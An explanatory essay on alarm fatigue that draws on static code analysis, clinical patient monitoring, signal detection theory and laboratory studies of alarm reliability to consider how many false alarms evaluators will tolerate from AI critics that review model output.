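# Alarm fatigue from false positives in static analysis and clinical monitoring, and what it suggests for AI critics

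## What counts as a false alarm in code checking, patient monitoring and AI critique

Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond more slowly to alarms, or stop responding, after exposure to many that needed no action. Most research on it comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound far more often than patients need help. Software developers have a similar problem with static analysis, which checks a program's code for likely bugs without running it. When most of the warnings are mistaken or trivial, developers stop reading them.

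AI critics, models that write critiques of another model's output to help someone judge it, also report flaws that do not exist. Code checking and patient monitoring have a much longer record, so they are a sensible place to look for how many false alarms people will tolerate before they respond late, ignore the warnings or abandon the system. Whether the answer also applies to critics depends partly on what each field has counted as a false alarm.

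### What each system reports

A static analysis tool runs a set of checks over source code and lists the places that match a known pattern of error, usually with a message, a category and a priority. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, describe a check that catches a call with its two arguments in the wrong order. The programmer meant to test that a user ID exists, but the code tests that the error message exists, which it always does, so the warning is correct. Many false warnings come from over-approximation, which *Pre-trained Model-based Actionable Warning Identification* (2024) describes as an inherent problem of these tools. They allow for program behaviour that can never occur. Suppose a function divides a total by the number of orders, and its only caller has already made sure there is at least one order. A tool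 that analyses the function in isolation will warn of a division by zero that cannot happen.

A bedside monitor tracks heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. If a reading stays outside its limits for a few seconds, the monitor sounds a tone or displays a message. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for a month. The default heart-rate limits in those units were 50 and 130 beats a minute, and the oxygen alarm was set at 90%. Other alarms come from software that searches the heart's electrical trace for dangerous rhythms. The most serious of these keep sounding until a clinician silences them, and a patient brushing their teeth can set one off because the movement disturbs the trace.

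A critic reads a question and an answer and writes comments, each tied to a quoted passage of the answer. The evaluator, the person judging the answer, reads the comments and then gives a rating, which may be used to train the model that wrote the answer. Deciding whether a comment on code is a false alarm can take as much expertise as judging the code itself. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes several critiques by CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained to review code. One concerns a short program for encrypting and decrypting text. CriticGPT objected that the program loaded a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and that it discarded the authentication tag, the value that lets a recipient detect tampering. According to the caption, at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but it does not identify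 which. Discarding the tag is a real weakness, so the hallucinated bug is probably the one about the library, although two libraries that install under the same name can collide.

### Wrong, unneeded or not understood

Some unwelcome warnings are wrong, like the toothbrushing alarm. Others are correct but call for no action. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm arising in the heart's lower chambers) that Drew and colleagues identified, 93% marked episodes too brief to treat. In code, a warning about an unreachable block is accurate but useless to a programmer who has just disabled that block to debug something else. The equivalent in a critique is the nitpick, which OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) defines as a small, unhelpful complaint. A third kind of warning is correct and important, but its reader does not understand it.

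Patient monitoring and code checking classify alarms differently. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) avoided the words "true" and "false" in their children's hospital study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, because studies define them so differently. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's physiological state. A valid alarm was also actionable if it led to an intervention or a bedside consultation, or if it should have led to one but staff missed or misread it. Google uses the term "effective false positive" for any warning after which the developer took no positive action.

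Google's definition depends on how the user reacts to a warning, while the clinical one depends on a reviewer's judgement of what the patient needed. If a developer is baffled by a warning about a real bug, Google counts it as an effective false positive, but an alarm for a real emergency is still actionable even if the nurse misreads it. If a mistaken code warning prompts a developer to tidy the code, Google does not count it as an effective false positive, whereas an invalid monitor alarm is nonactionable whatever anyone does next. A toolmaker can therefore reduce effective false positives just by explaining the warnings better, without changing which faults the tool finds.

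| The warning is... | Bedside monitoring | Code checking at Google | AI critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | invalid, therefore nonactionable | effective false positive, unless the developer improves the code anyway | hallucinated flaw |
| correct, but needs no action | valid but nonactionable | effective false positive, if the developer leaves the code alone | nitpick |
| correct and important, but not understood | actionable | effective false positive, if the developer therefore does nothing | no settled term |

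The gap in the last column comes from how the critiques were rated. In McAleese and colleagues' study, paid reviewers rated critiques on a form with separate questions about nitpicks and fake problems. On the test sets, the reviewers could see a description of a known bug while rating. This made it easier to tell whether a critique caught the bug, but the ratings don't measure whether an evaluator without the description would have understood the critique.

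### Two quantities called the "false positive rate"

A warning system's precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, and its recall is the share of real faults that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that contain a fault, which depends on the material being checked and not on the system.

"False positive rate" is easier to misread, because people use it for two different fractions. Software engineers usually mean false warnings divided by all warnings. Statisticians call that the false discovery rate, and it equals one minus precision. Statisticians use "false positive rate" to mean false warnings divided by all faultless cases.

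A famous set of tornado forecasts from 1884 shows how far apart the two can be. The counts are in CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian centre for weather and climate research:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Of Finley's 100 tornado warnings, 72 were false, so the false discovery rate was 72% and precision was 28%. The same forecasts had a false-alarm rate per sound case of only 2.6%, because there were 2,752 occasions without a tornado. Recall was 55% (28 of 51) and the base rate was 1.8%. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging these forecasts, because Finley was right 96.6% of the time, while a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

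Specialists also confuse the terms. Meteorologists call the first fraction the false alarm ratio and the second the false alarm rate. *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) corrects one group's use of "rate" where they meant "ratio".

One reason to prefer the first fraction in code checking is that the second requires a count of sound cases, and code has no obvious unit for counting them (a line, a function, a file?). *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined 433 warnings on advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent and classed 328 of them as false, a false discovery rate of 76%. The sample contains only flagged code, so the second fraction can't be calculated from it. The first fraction is also closer to what the reader of warnings experiences. Each Tencent warning took 10 to 20 minutes to inspect, so inspecting the 328 false ones would take about 55 to 109 hours.

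For AI critics, the false alarm rate also depends on whether one counts individual claims or whole critiques. McAleese and colleagues informally describe precision as the chance that each claim in a critique is true, but their form asks whether the critique as a whole contains at least one fake problem. CriticGPT in its standard setting commented on four passages on average. If each of four comments had an independent 10% chance of being invented, precision would be 90%, but 34% of critiques would contain at least one invented problem. Such a critic would meet a 10% limit on false alarms if the limit applied to comments, but would far exceed it if the limit applied to critiques.

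### Why published shares of false alarms differ so much

Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, cite earlier findings that 15.3% of intensive care alarms were false, that 43.6% were false positives, and that 85% to 99% required no clinical intervention. Patients and equipment vary between hospitals, but a change of definition alone can produce a gap this large. When Bonafide and colleagues rated the same intensive care alarms for both validity and actionability, 75.6% were valid and 12.9% were actionable, so the "false" share was 24% if the word means invalid and 87% if it means not actionable. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* puts "false alarms" from monitors at 86% to 99.5%. That range is so close to the third figure from Lu and colleagues that it probably describes alarms needing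 no intervention.

The meaning of "actionable" also varies. Bonafide and colleagues counted a bedside consultation as enough to make an alarm actionable. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, do not count assessing the patient, changing the alarm limits or repositioning a sensor. Their method labels alarms from records of what staff did, so an alarm for an emergency that everyone missed would be labelled nonactionable. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* applies "nonactionable" only to correct alarms, which excludes the toothbrushing alarm.

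Software figures are just as imprecise. *Understanding Static Code Warnings* (2019) reports that earlier work put the share of warnings developers would not act on anywhere from 35% to 91%. Researchers often infer that share from a project's history, without asking anyone. They call a warning actionable only if it is gone from a later version of the code. *ACWRecommender* (2023) used this rule and counted 538 actionable warnings and 30,590 "false alarms" in popular C projects, so 98% of the warnings were classed as false.

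A warning can remain in code for reasons unrelated to its merits. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025), which counts unaddressed warnings as non-actionable, acknowledges that developers who do not use the tools may never have seen them. To limit this problem, the study chose well-maintained projects and required that a warning survive several revisions. This reduces the effect of one inattentive programmer, but a whole team may still never have run the tool. Nor does a warning's disappearance prove that it was actionable. For *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (2022), people re-examined 1,357 warnings that had disappeared from the code. They judged 49% actionable and 13% false alarms, and could not settle the rest. Often the code had changed for an unrelated reason.

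This is a serious defect when studying tolerance, because warnings that nobody saw are not evidence of what people will put up with, however large the dataset. The most useful figures come from people who read the warnings and then decided what to do about them.

### Habituation and distrust

Alarm fatigue, the response to all these alarms, has no agreed definition either. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many described it only loosely. Their own working definition includes sensory overload, emotional strain and reduced responsiveness. They also counted 27 ways of measuring the condition, most of them questionnaires. Developers and evaluators do not work amid constant noise, so the comparison with them rests on reduced responsiveness, meaning late or missing responses.

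Two processes can lead to a late or missing response. In habituation, the person no longer notices the signal. In learned distrust, often called the "crying wolf" effect, the person notices the signal but discounts it because earlier ones came to nothing. Nurses interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described both. One compared habituation to building up a tolerance, so that "your threshold for alarms increases". Another described hearing and dismissing an alarm that keeps recurring several days into a patient's stay, saying "I would just press the button to silence it".

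It is not always possible to tell afterwards whether staff failed to notice an alarm or noticed it and dismissed it. Drew and colleagues describe a case, reported in the press in 2010, in which a hospital patient's monitor gave repeated low-heart-rate alarms before a fatal cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. This looks like habituation, though people can also notice an alarm, dismiss it and forget it. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* rates conditioned inattention as more dangerous than active dismissal.

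The distinction between habituation and distrust affects how to measure a tolerable level of false alarms. Habituation should depend on the total number of signals a person meets, and Michels and colleagues note that too many true alarms can also cause fatigue. Distrust should depend on the share of signals that are false. If a hospital halved its alarms but the same proportion were false, its nurses might notice them more readily but trust them no more than before. With an AI critic, distrust is the likelier problem because evaluators open its comments on purpose, although someone who reads hundreds of critiques a week may well start to skim.

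## Theory: why rare faults produce mostly false alarms, and when ignoring them is rational

People may come to distrust a system because most of its warnings are false. The share of warnings that are false depends on both how good the detector is and how rare the faults are.

### From base rate to precision

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, 10 of them faulty, and a static analysis tool flags 90% of faulty functions and 5% of sound ones. It flags 9 of the 10 faulty functions and about 50 of the 990 sound ones. The developer gets about 59 warnings, 9 of them correct, so precision is about 15%.

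Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate per sound case. A function picked at random is both faulty and flagged with probability br, and both sound and flagged with probability (1 − b)f. Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

In the example that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154. Here is the same tool on programs with different numbers of faults:

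| Faulty functions per 1,000 | Correct warnings | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

While faults are rare, nearly all the functions are sound, so the number of false warnings barely depends on the fault rate. A tool's precision on one project is therefore a poor guide to its precision on another, and precision falls as a team fixes bugs. An AI critic with a fixed recall and false-alarm rate would likewise lose precision as the model it reviewed improved.

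Better recall hardly improves precision when faults are this rare. If the tool caught all 10 faults, precision would rise only from 15% to 17%. To reach 50% precision with recall unchanged, the tool would have to flag about 0.9% of sound functions instead of 5%.

Computer security has a more extreme version of the problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 is evidence of an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms, even with enough time to investigate them all, but acknowledged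 that nobody had tested this in intrusion detection. Collisions are also rare, and *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same argument about warnings in cars.

### Why fewer false alarms usually means more misses

A designer can't simply lower the false-alarm rate and keep recall unchanged. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines distinguish signals from noise, explains why.

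The detector reduces each case to a single number, the strength of the evidence for a fault, and raises an alarm if that number is above a cut-off called the criterion. Faulty cases tend to score higher than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some sound code looks strange and some faulty code looks ordinary. Lowering the criterion therefore catches more faulty cases but also flags more sound ones. Reducing both missed faults and false alarms requires evidence that separates the two groups better. A tool gets such evidence by examining a function's callers as well as the function itself.

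The standard version of the theory assumes that the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, or d′. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the formula d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. They describe a d′ of 0 as chance performance and 5 as nearly perfect. The tool in the example has a d′ of about 2.9. The first four rows below keep that sensitivity and vary only the criterion, again with 10 faulty functions in 1,000. In the last row, the tool has better evidence, with a d′ of 3.6.

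| Setting | Faults flagged | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low criterion | 9.8 | 198 | 5% |
| Original criterion | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |
| High criterion | 7.3 | 9.9 | 42% |
| Very high criterion | 4.3 | 1.0 | 81% |
| Better evidence | 9.0 | 9.9 | 48% |

High precision alone therefore doesn't show that a detector is good, because the detector may just have a high criterion. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, count separating accuracy from bias among the main advantages of standard signal detection theory. They also point out that the standard theory sorts every case as either signal or noise. A nitpick in a critique doesn't fit either category very well.

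### When a person checks the machine's alarms

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, concluded that when a person checks a machine's alarms, as in aircraft cockpits and power-plant control rooms, designers could gain a lot by choosing the machine's criterion to suit the person's workload. They modelled the machine and the person as two detectors, each with noisy evidence that partly overlaps with the other's. The machine raises an alarm, and the person may then look at the data and confirm or reject it. In their analysis, the pair's performance depended heavily on how the machine's criterion interacted with the person's way of monitoring. Designers usually set the criterion to best balance the machine's own misses and false alarms, which the analysis showed is the wrong target when a person checks the alarms.

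The figures in the table illustrate this, with much simpler arithmetic than Sorkin and Woods's model. Suppose a designer considers a missed fault 30 times as bad as a false warning. If only the tool's errors count, the original criterion has the lowest penalty of the four, at 79.5 units against 92 for the high criterion. But suppose the developer who receives the warnings has time to examine only 20, can't tell beforehand which are promising, and always recognises a real fault on inspection. With the original criterion, the developer examines about a third of the warnings and finds 3 faults. With the high criterion, the developer examines all 17 warnings and finds 7.

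The tool flags fewer faults at the high criterion, but the developer finds more than twice as many. Raising the criterion again would leave some of the developer's time unused, because there would be only about 5 warnings to examine and 4 faults to find. A developer with time for 60 warnings would do better with the original setting. The best criterion therefore depends on who will read the warnings and how much time they have.

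Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, infer from Sorkin and Woods that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. Their own results seem to conflict with this. Student pilots steered with a joystick while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course, and did better at both tasks with an alert that produced four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers of each. However, 46 of the 80 aircraft in each condition were on a collision course. By the paper's counts for the simple on-off alert, precision was 78% with the balanced version and 72% with the one prone to false alarms. This is good evidence against setting the criterion too high when faults are common, but it has little bearing on a tool whose warnings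 are wrong 85% of the time.

### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system informs its user both when it sounds and when it is silent. In the example, only 15% of warnings are right, but 99.9% of unflagged functions are fault-free, because just one of the roughly 940 is faulty. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), introduced the terms compliance, for acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, for trusting that all is well when it is silent.

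In principle, compliance should depend only on precision, and reliance only on how often the absence of a warning is correct. False alarms should then reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. If people behaved this way, a developer could grow sceptical of the tool's warnings and still rightly leave unflagged functions alone.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students who had to track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no alarm and some had a perfect one. For the others, the alarm made 32 errors in 80 trials, either all false alarms or all misses, and the experimenters told them which kind to expect. As the theory predicts, students whose alarm missed failures paid more attention to the gauge and tracked less well, but responded to true alarms as fast as students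 with a perfect alarm, in about 0.4 seconds. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.7 seconds to respond to true ones. Their tracking also suffered before any alarm had sounded, although their alarm never missed a failure and they could therefore trust its silence.

One possible reason is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and lower people's opinion of the whole system. Another is that the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so the students may have been checking the gauge to prepare for it rather than because they distrusted its silence. Dixon and colleagues doubted the second explanation because preparation should have made the students' decisions faster.

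*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) describes a later experiment that removed some of these complications. Sixty students judged whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3. They saw a red or green cue before every picture and got feedback after every answer, which made the two kinds of error about equally visible. Varying the accuracy of the green "no threat" cue between 75% and 95% had no detectable effect on how students responded to red, but varying the accuracy of red changed how they responded to green. Students relied on green when red was right 95% of the time but showed no reliance on it when red was right 75% of the time, although green was 90% accurate in both groups. Each group had only 15 students, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of green's accuracy on responses to red.

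Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's fuller report on this work, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), found the same asymmetry in people's decision thresholds and response times, but not in their subjective estimates. Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) describes the literature as mixed, and people in its own study adjusted reliance and compliance separately. The distinction is useful, but the two aren't strictly independent in every task, and when they aren't, false alarms usually do wider damage than misses. Whether lost reliance is harmful depends on the critic's recall. If a critic misses many flaws, evaluators who stop trusting its silence will rightly read the rest of the answer more carefully.

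### How low precision wastes the true alarms

A correct warning has value only if someone acts on it. If developers act on a share h of all warnings and can't tell true from false, they fix, on average, a share h of the flagged faults. In the example, a fall in h from 100% to 30% would reduce the faults fixed from 9 to 2.7, while the tool's measured recall stayed the same. If the designer responded to the unfixed faults by lowering the criterion, the tool would give more false warnings, and h would probably fall further. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds this effect to a standard model of weather warnings by making the public's compliance depend on the false-alarm rate. A forecaster who allows for this effect should choose a different warning threshold from one who assumes that everyone will comply.

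People may also give up altogether. Shape of Code's *Two models of developer response to false positive warnings* (2010) sketches two ways a developer might decide to stop. In the first, the developer keeps a running score, adding a point for each correct warning and subtracting one for each false warning. If 25% of warnings are false, the chance that correct warnings stay ahead throughout is 75% minus 25%, or 50%. That formula fits a developer who quits when the score returns to zero. The post describes one who quits only when the score is negative, and that developer would finish about two-thirds of the time. In the second, the developer stops after an unbroken run of false warnings. If the limit is three in a row and warnings are independent, this developer would last for 84 warnings on average when 25% are false, 14 when half are false, and about 4 at the example's 85%.

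Neither model is based on data, but both show how luck and the order of warnings can matter. Two developers could use the same tool and reach opposite conclusions because one of them saw the false warnings first. The developer who stopped using it would have no way of noticing if it improved.

The post also quotes an email from Paul Anderson, who suggests that someone who has seen many false positives is more likely to mistake a true positive for a false one. If so, developers will underestimate the tool's precision, and each mistake will seem to confirm their estimate. Any study that relies on developers to label the warnings would also underestimate precision.

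### Is ignoring alarms a failing?

Much writing on alarm fatigue treats ignored alarms as a problem to fix, usually by changing the system. Hussain, Dewey and Weibel (2017), in *Reducing alarm fatigue*, list alarm fatigue among the critical design problems of patient monitoring. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes a tired operator who ignores a display prone to false alarms as showing under-reliance, and proposes software to correct it.

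But if an alarm is usually wrong, it may be sensible to discount it. Bartlett and McCarley give the ideal rule for a person who has some evidence of their own and considers false alarms and missed faults equally bad. After a warning with precision p, the person should accept it only if their own evidence favours a fault by more than (1 − p)/p to one. At 15% precision, that threshold is 5.5 to one. At 90%, it is one to nine, so the person should accept the warning unless their own evidence is at least nine to one against a fault. A developer who glances at a warning from the first tool, sees nothing wrong and moves on is roughly following this rule.

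Ignoring a warning without looking at it can also be rational if checking takes too long. At 15 minutes a warning, the middle of the range in the Tencent study, and 15% precision, a developer would spend 100 minutes on average for every real fault. That is worthwhile for a security hole but not for a cosmetic defect, so the precision at which checking becomes worthwhile depends on how serious the fault is. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a family of models that assume people already work this way, attending to information according to its expected value and the effort of getting it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding, since acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

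The weak point of this defence is that the person who saves the time often isn't the one harmed by a missed fault. A developer who ignores a warning saves the 15 minutes, but the software's users suffer the bug if the warning was right. An intensive care nurse who silences an alarm may be making good use of a crowded shift, but the patient carries the risk. Discounting warnings can therefore be rational for the individual and still be bad for the hospital or the company.

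Counting ignored alarms makes it hard to tell sensible discounting from fatigue. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that compliance and reliance describe only what people do, not why they do it. Changing one condition at a time would be more informative. Doubling the number of alarms while keeping precision and the time available for each alarm the same should lower the response rate only if people are habituating. A person who discounts alarms rationally should also be selective, ignoring the kinds of alarm that have proved worthless but still answering those that are usually right or very serious. A fatigued person would be more likely to miss both kinds.

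Another test is whether people ignore fewer alarms when the alarms are easier to check, as a rational person should. Schuler describes a series of experiments in which people ignored many low-precision alarms when they had no way to check them, far fewer when they did, and more again when a second task became harder. This pattern fits a weighing of benefits and drawbacks much better than it fits habituation, although laboratory sessions may be too short for habituation to develop.

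Other findings show that people don't calculate very well. Many match their response rate to the alarm's precision when always or never responding would serve them better. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, when the cues were right at least 90% of the time, students would have scored higher by obeying them and disregarding the pictures. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports that people in a simulated driving task ignored warnings from both a more and a less reliable system, which suggests that they weren't tracking reliability. Ignoring both might still have been reasonable if they could see the hazards well enough without the warnings.

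The most direct test would be to improve an alarm that people have learned to ignore, tell them its new precision, show them some examples and see whether they begin to respond. If they weren't told, a slow return to responding would prove little, because people who no longer read the warnings can't discover that the warnings have improved.

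## Laboratory experiments on alarms of varying reliability

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set how often an alarm is right, randomly assign people to more or less reliable versions, and compare their responses. If people with the less reliable alarm respond less, its unreliability is the likely cause. In most of these experiments, students do something that needs steady attention, such as keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick, while an alarm reports faults in a second task. They often earn points or money for both tasks, so time spent on a false alarm reduces what they earn.

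### Responses at different levels of precision

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how long people took to leave a tracking task and answer a warning. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick answers. People answered quickly when precision, the share of warnings that were true, was high, and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low precision, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that quick responses predominated in the 1995 experiment when at least 39% of warnings were true, and slow ones predominated at 25%, the lowest level tested.

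Getty and colleagues concluded that their participants' strategies were close to the best available under the experiment's bonuses and penalties, so the change in behavior at 25% precision should not be read as the point at which people lose patience with alarms. With a heavier penalty for slow answers, the change would presumably have come at a lower precision.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or none.

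Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75 of 100 alarms are true. A person who answers all of them is right 75 times. A person who matches, by answering 75 at random, will on average answer 56 of the true alarms and ignore 6 of the false ones, for a total of 62 or 63 right. If only 25 of the 100 alarms are true, matching again gives 62 or 63 right, while ignoring every alarm gives 75. But ignoring every alarm also means missing all 25 real faults, so it is the better policy only if a miss is not much worse than a false alarm. Manzey and colleagues suspect that some people match as a compromise, because they are reluctant to ignore alarms altogether. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe the same habit outside alarm tasks, with people spreading their choices among options with different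 chances of a reward even when this lowers their total.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants and a wider range of precision. Students played chemical plant operators. A light turned red or green as each container of product went by, and the students had to decide whether to send it back while also doing mental arithmetic for another part of the plant. In every condition, the light turned red for 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones. The experimenters varied only the share of containers that were bad, which gave precisions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Everyone practised with feedback and then saw the light's true record.

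In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, they were answering about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were true. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so answering an alarm was the better choice only if it was more likely true than false. The response rate jumped between 50% and 70% precision, which is about where it would jump for people trying to score points.

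At 50% precision and below, the average response rates looked like matching, but individual students' rates did not. Of the 35 students at those levels, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. Even the students who answered only some alarms usually answered more than matching would predict.

Averages were just as misleading in Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, which followed 41 students through 100 short trials with an alert that was right 70% of the time, a figure they weren't told. By the last quarter of the trials, 31 of the 41 were at an extreme. About half of those acted on almost every alert without checking, and the rest almost never did. Across the whole group, the share of alerts acted on without checking rose from 29% in the first quarter to 54% in the last, which made it look as if the students were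 gradually approaching 70%.

The same average response rate can therefore describe two different teams. If a team acts on half of its warnings, every developer may be skipping some of them, or half of the developers may be skipping all of theirs. In the second case, if each warning goes to only one developer, some parts of the program effectively have no warning system.

### When people can check the alarm

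Developers can look at the code behind a warning, so an experiment in which participants cannot check alarms exaggerates the problem. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 80 new students could open an image that showed for certain whether a container was bad. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic.

Students now almost never ignored alarms. Even at 10% precision, most checked nearly every alarm, although nine in ten were false. This made their decisions after alarms more accurate at 10% precision (98% correct) than at 70% (82% correct), where more of them acted on the alarm without checking it. The checking also reduced the number of arithmetic orders they completed. Students in the three groups with the least precise alarms completed about 61 on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

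The third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, but this made little difference, and only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. The fourth returned to a short check but gave students another task to do. Those with the 10% alarm now ignored most of its warnings, while those with the 30% alarm still checked most of theirs. People seem to have tolerated low precision as long as they had time to spare.

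These checks were much easier than the ones developers or evaluators make. A check took 14 seconds, compared with 10 to 20 minutes per warning at Tencent, and the image in the experiment always showed whether the alarm was correct. Someone who studies a critique of unfamiliar code may still not know whether the bug is real.

Schuler's meta-analysis of published experiments found the same general pattern. As precision rose, people obeyed a larger share of alarms without checking (slope 0.74) and checked a smaller share (slope −0.52). If precision dropped by ten points, blind obedience would fall by about seven points and checking would rise by about five. On these figures, people would check most of the alarms they no longer obeyed blindly and ignore only a few. The analysis can't show whether people give up on alarms below a certain precision, because it fits a straight line, which would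 miss such a threshold.

### The 70% crossover

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon synthesized research on how reliable an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. Automation researchers often cite their estimate that an aid with a reliability below about 0.70 is worse than none. They drew 35 comparisons from 20 studies, though Rein, Masalonis and colleagues put the number of studies at 16 in *Separation Management* (2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

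In all the experiments, people could see the same raw data as the aid and knew that the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison as positive if people did significantly better with the aid, negative if significantly worse, and zero if there was no significant difference. They fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

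Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, including those in which it is rightly silent:

reliability = (true alarms + correct silences) / all cases

Precision counts only an aid's warnings, while reliability also counts its silences, so the two can differ widely. The static analysis tool in the earlier example classified about 95% of functions correctly and would pass the 0.70 test, although 85% of its warnings were false. The miss-prone alarm in Dixon and colleagues' experiment never gave a false alarm, so its precision was 100%, but its reliability was 60% because it missed most failures. The crossover is therefore a level of reliability, and it doesn't mean that 70% of an aid's warnings must be correct.

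Reliability also depends on how many uneventful cases one counts. Rein and colleagues wanted a standard for the Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft are due to come too close. Its reliability was above their threshold when they gave it credit for all the pairs of aircraft in the test set that it had correctly left unflagged, but below the threshold when they gave it no credit for those pairs. A code checker's reliability would likewise rise if one counted each line as a case instead of each function.

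Rein and colleagues also redid the synthesis. They dropped seven of the studies, mostly because these did not compare each aid directly with unaided work, and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They also replaced the scores with effect sizes, which divide the difference between aided and unaided performance by the spread in people's results. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Their crossover was 0.65, close to the original, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained about a quarter of the variation in effects. They found no dependable relationship between effects and precision, so they could not set a minimum precision.

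Some comparisons in their data show why. A positive effect means people did better with the aid. Several experiments measured performance in more than one way.

| Task | Other tasks at the same time? | Reliability | Precision | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a gauge, alarm prone to false alarms | yes | 60% | 56% | −2.2 and −2.4 |
| Watching a gauge, alarm prone to misses | yes | 60% | 100% | −1.0 and +0.4 |
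| Driving | no | 71% | 56% | +1.1 |
| Visual search | no | 75% | 23% | +1.0 and +1.8 |
| Air traffic control | yes | 75% | 75% | +0.5 |
| Baggage screening | no | 78% | 47% | +0.6 to +2.5 |

Two of these aids had a precision of 56%, but one helped drivers a good deal while the other badly hurt the performance of students watching a gauge. The visual search aid helped even though more than three-quarters of its alarms were false. Competing work may account for much of the difference, because people used every harmful aid while doing something else. But some aids used alongside other work did no harm, and the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

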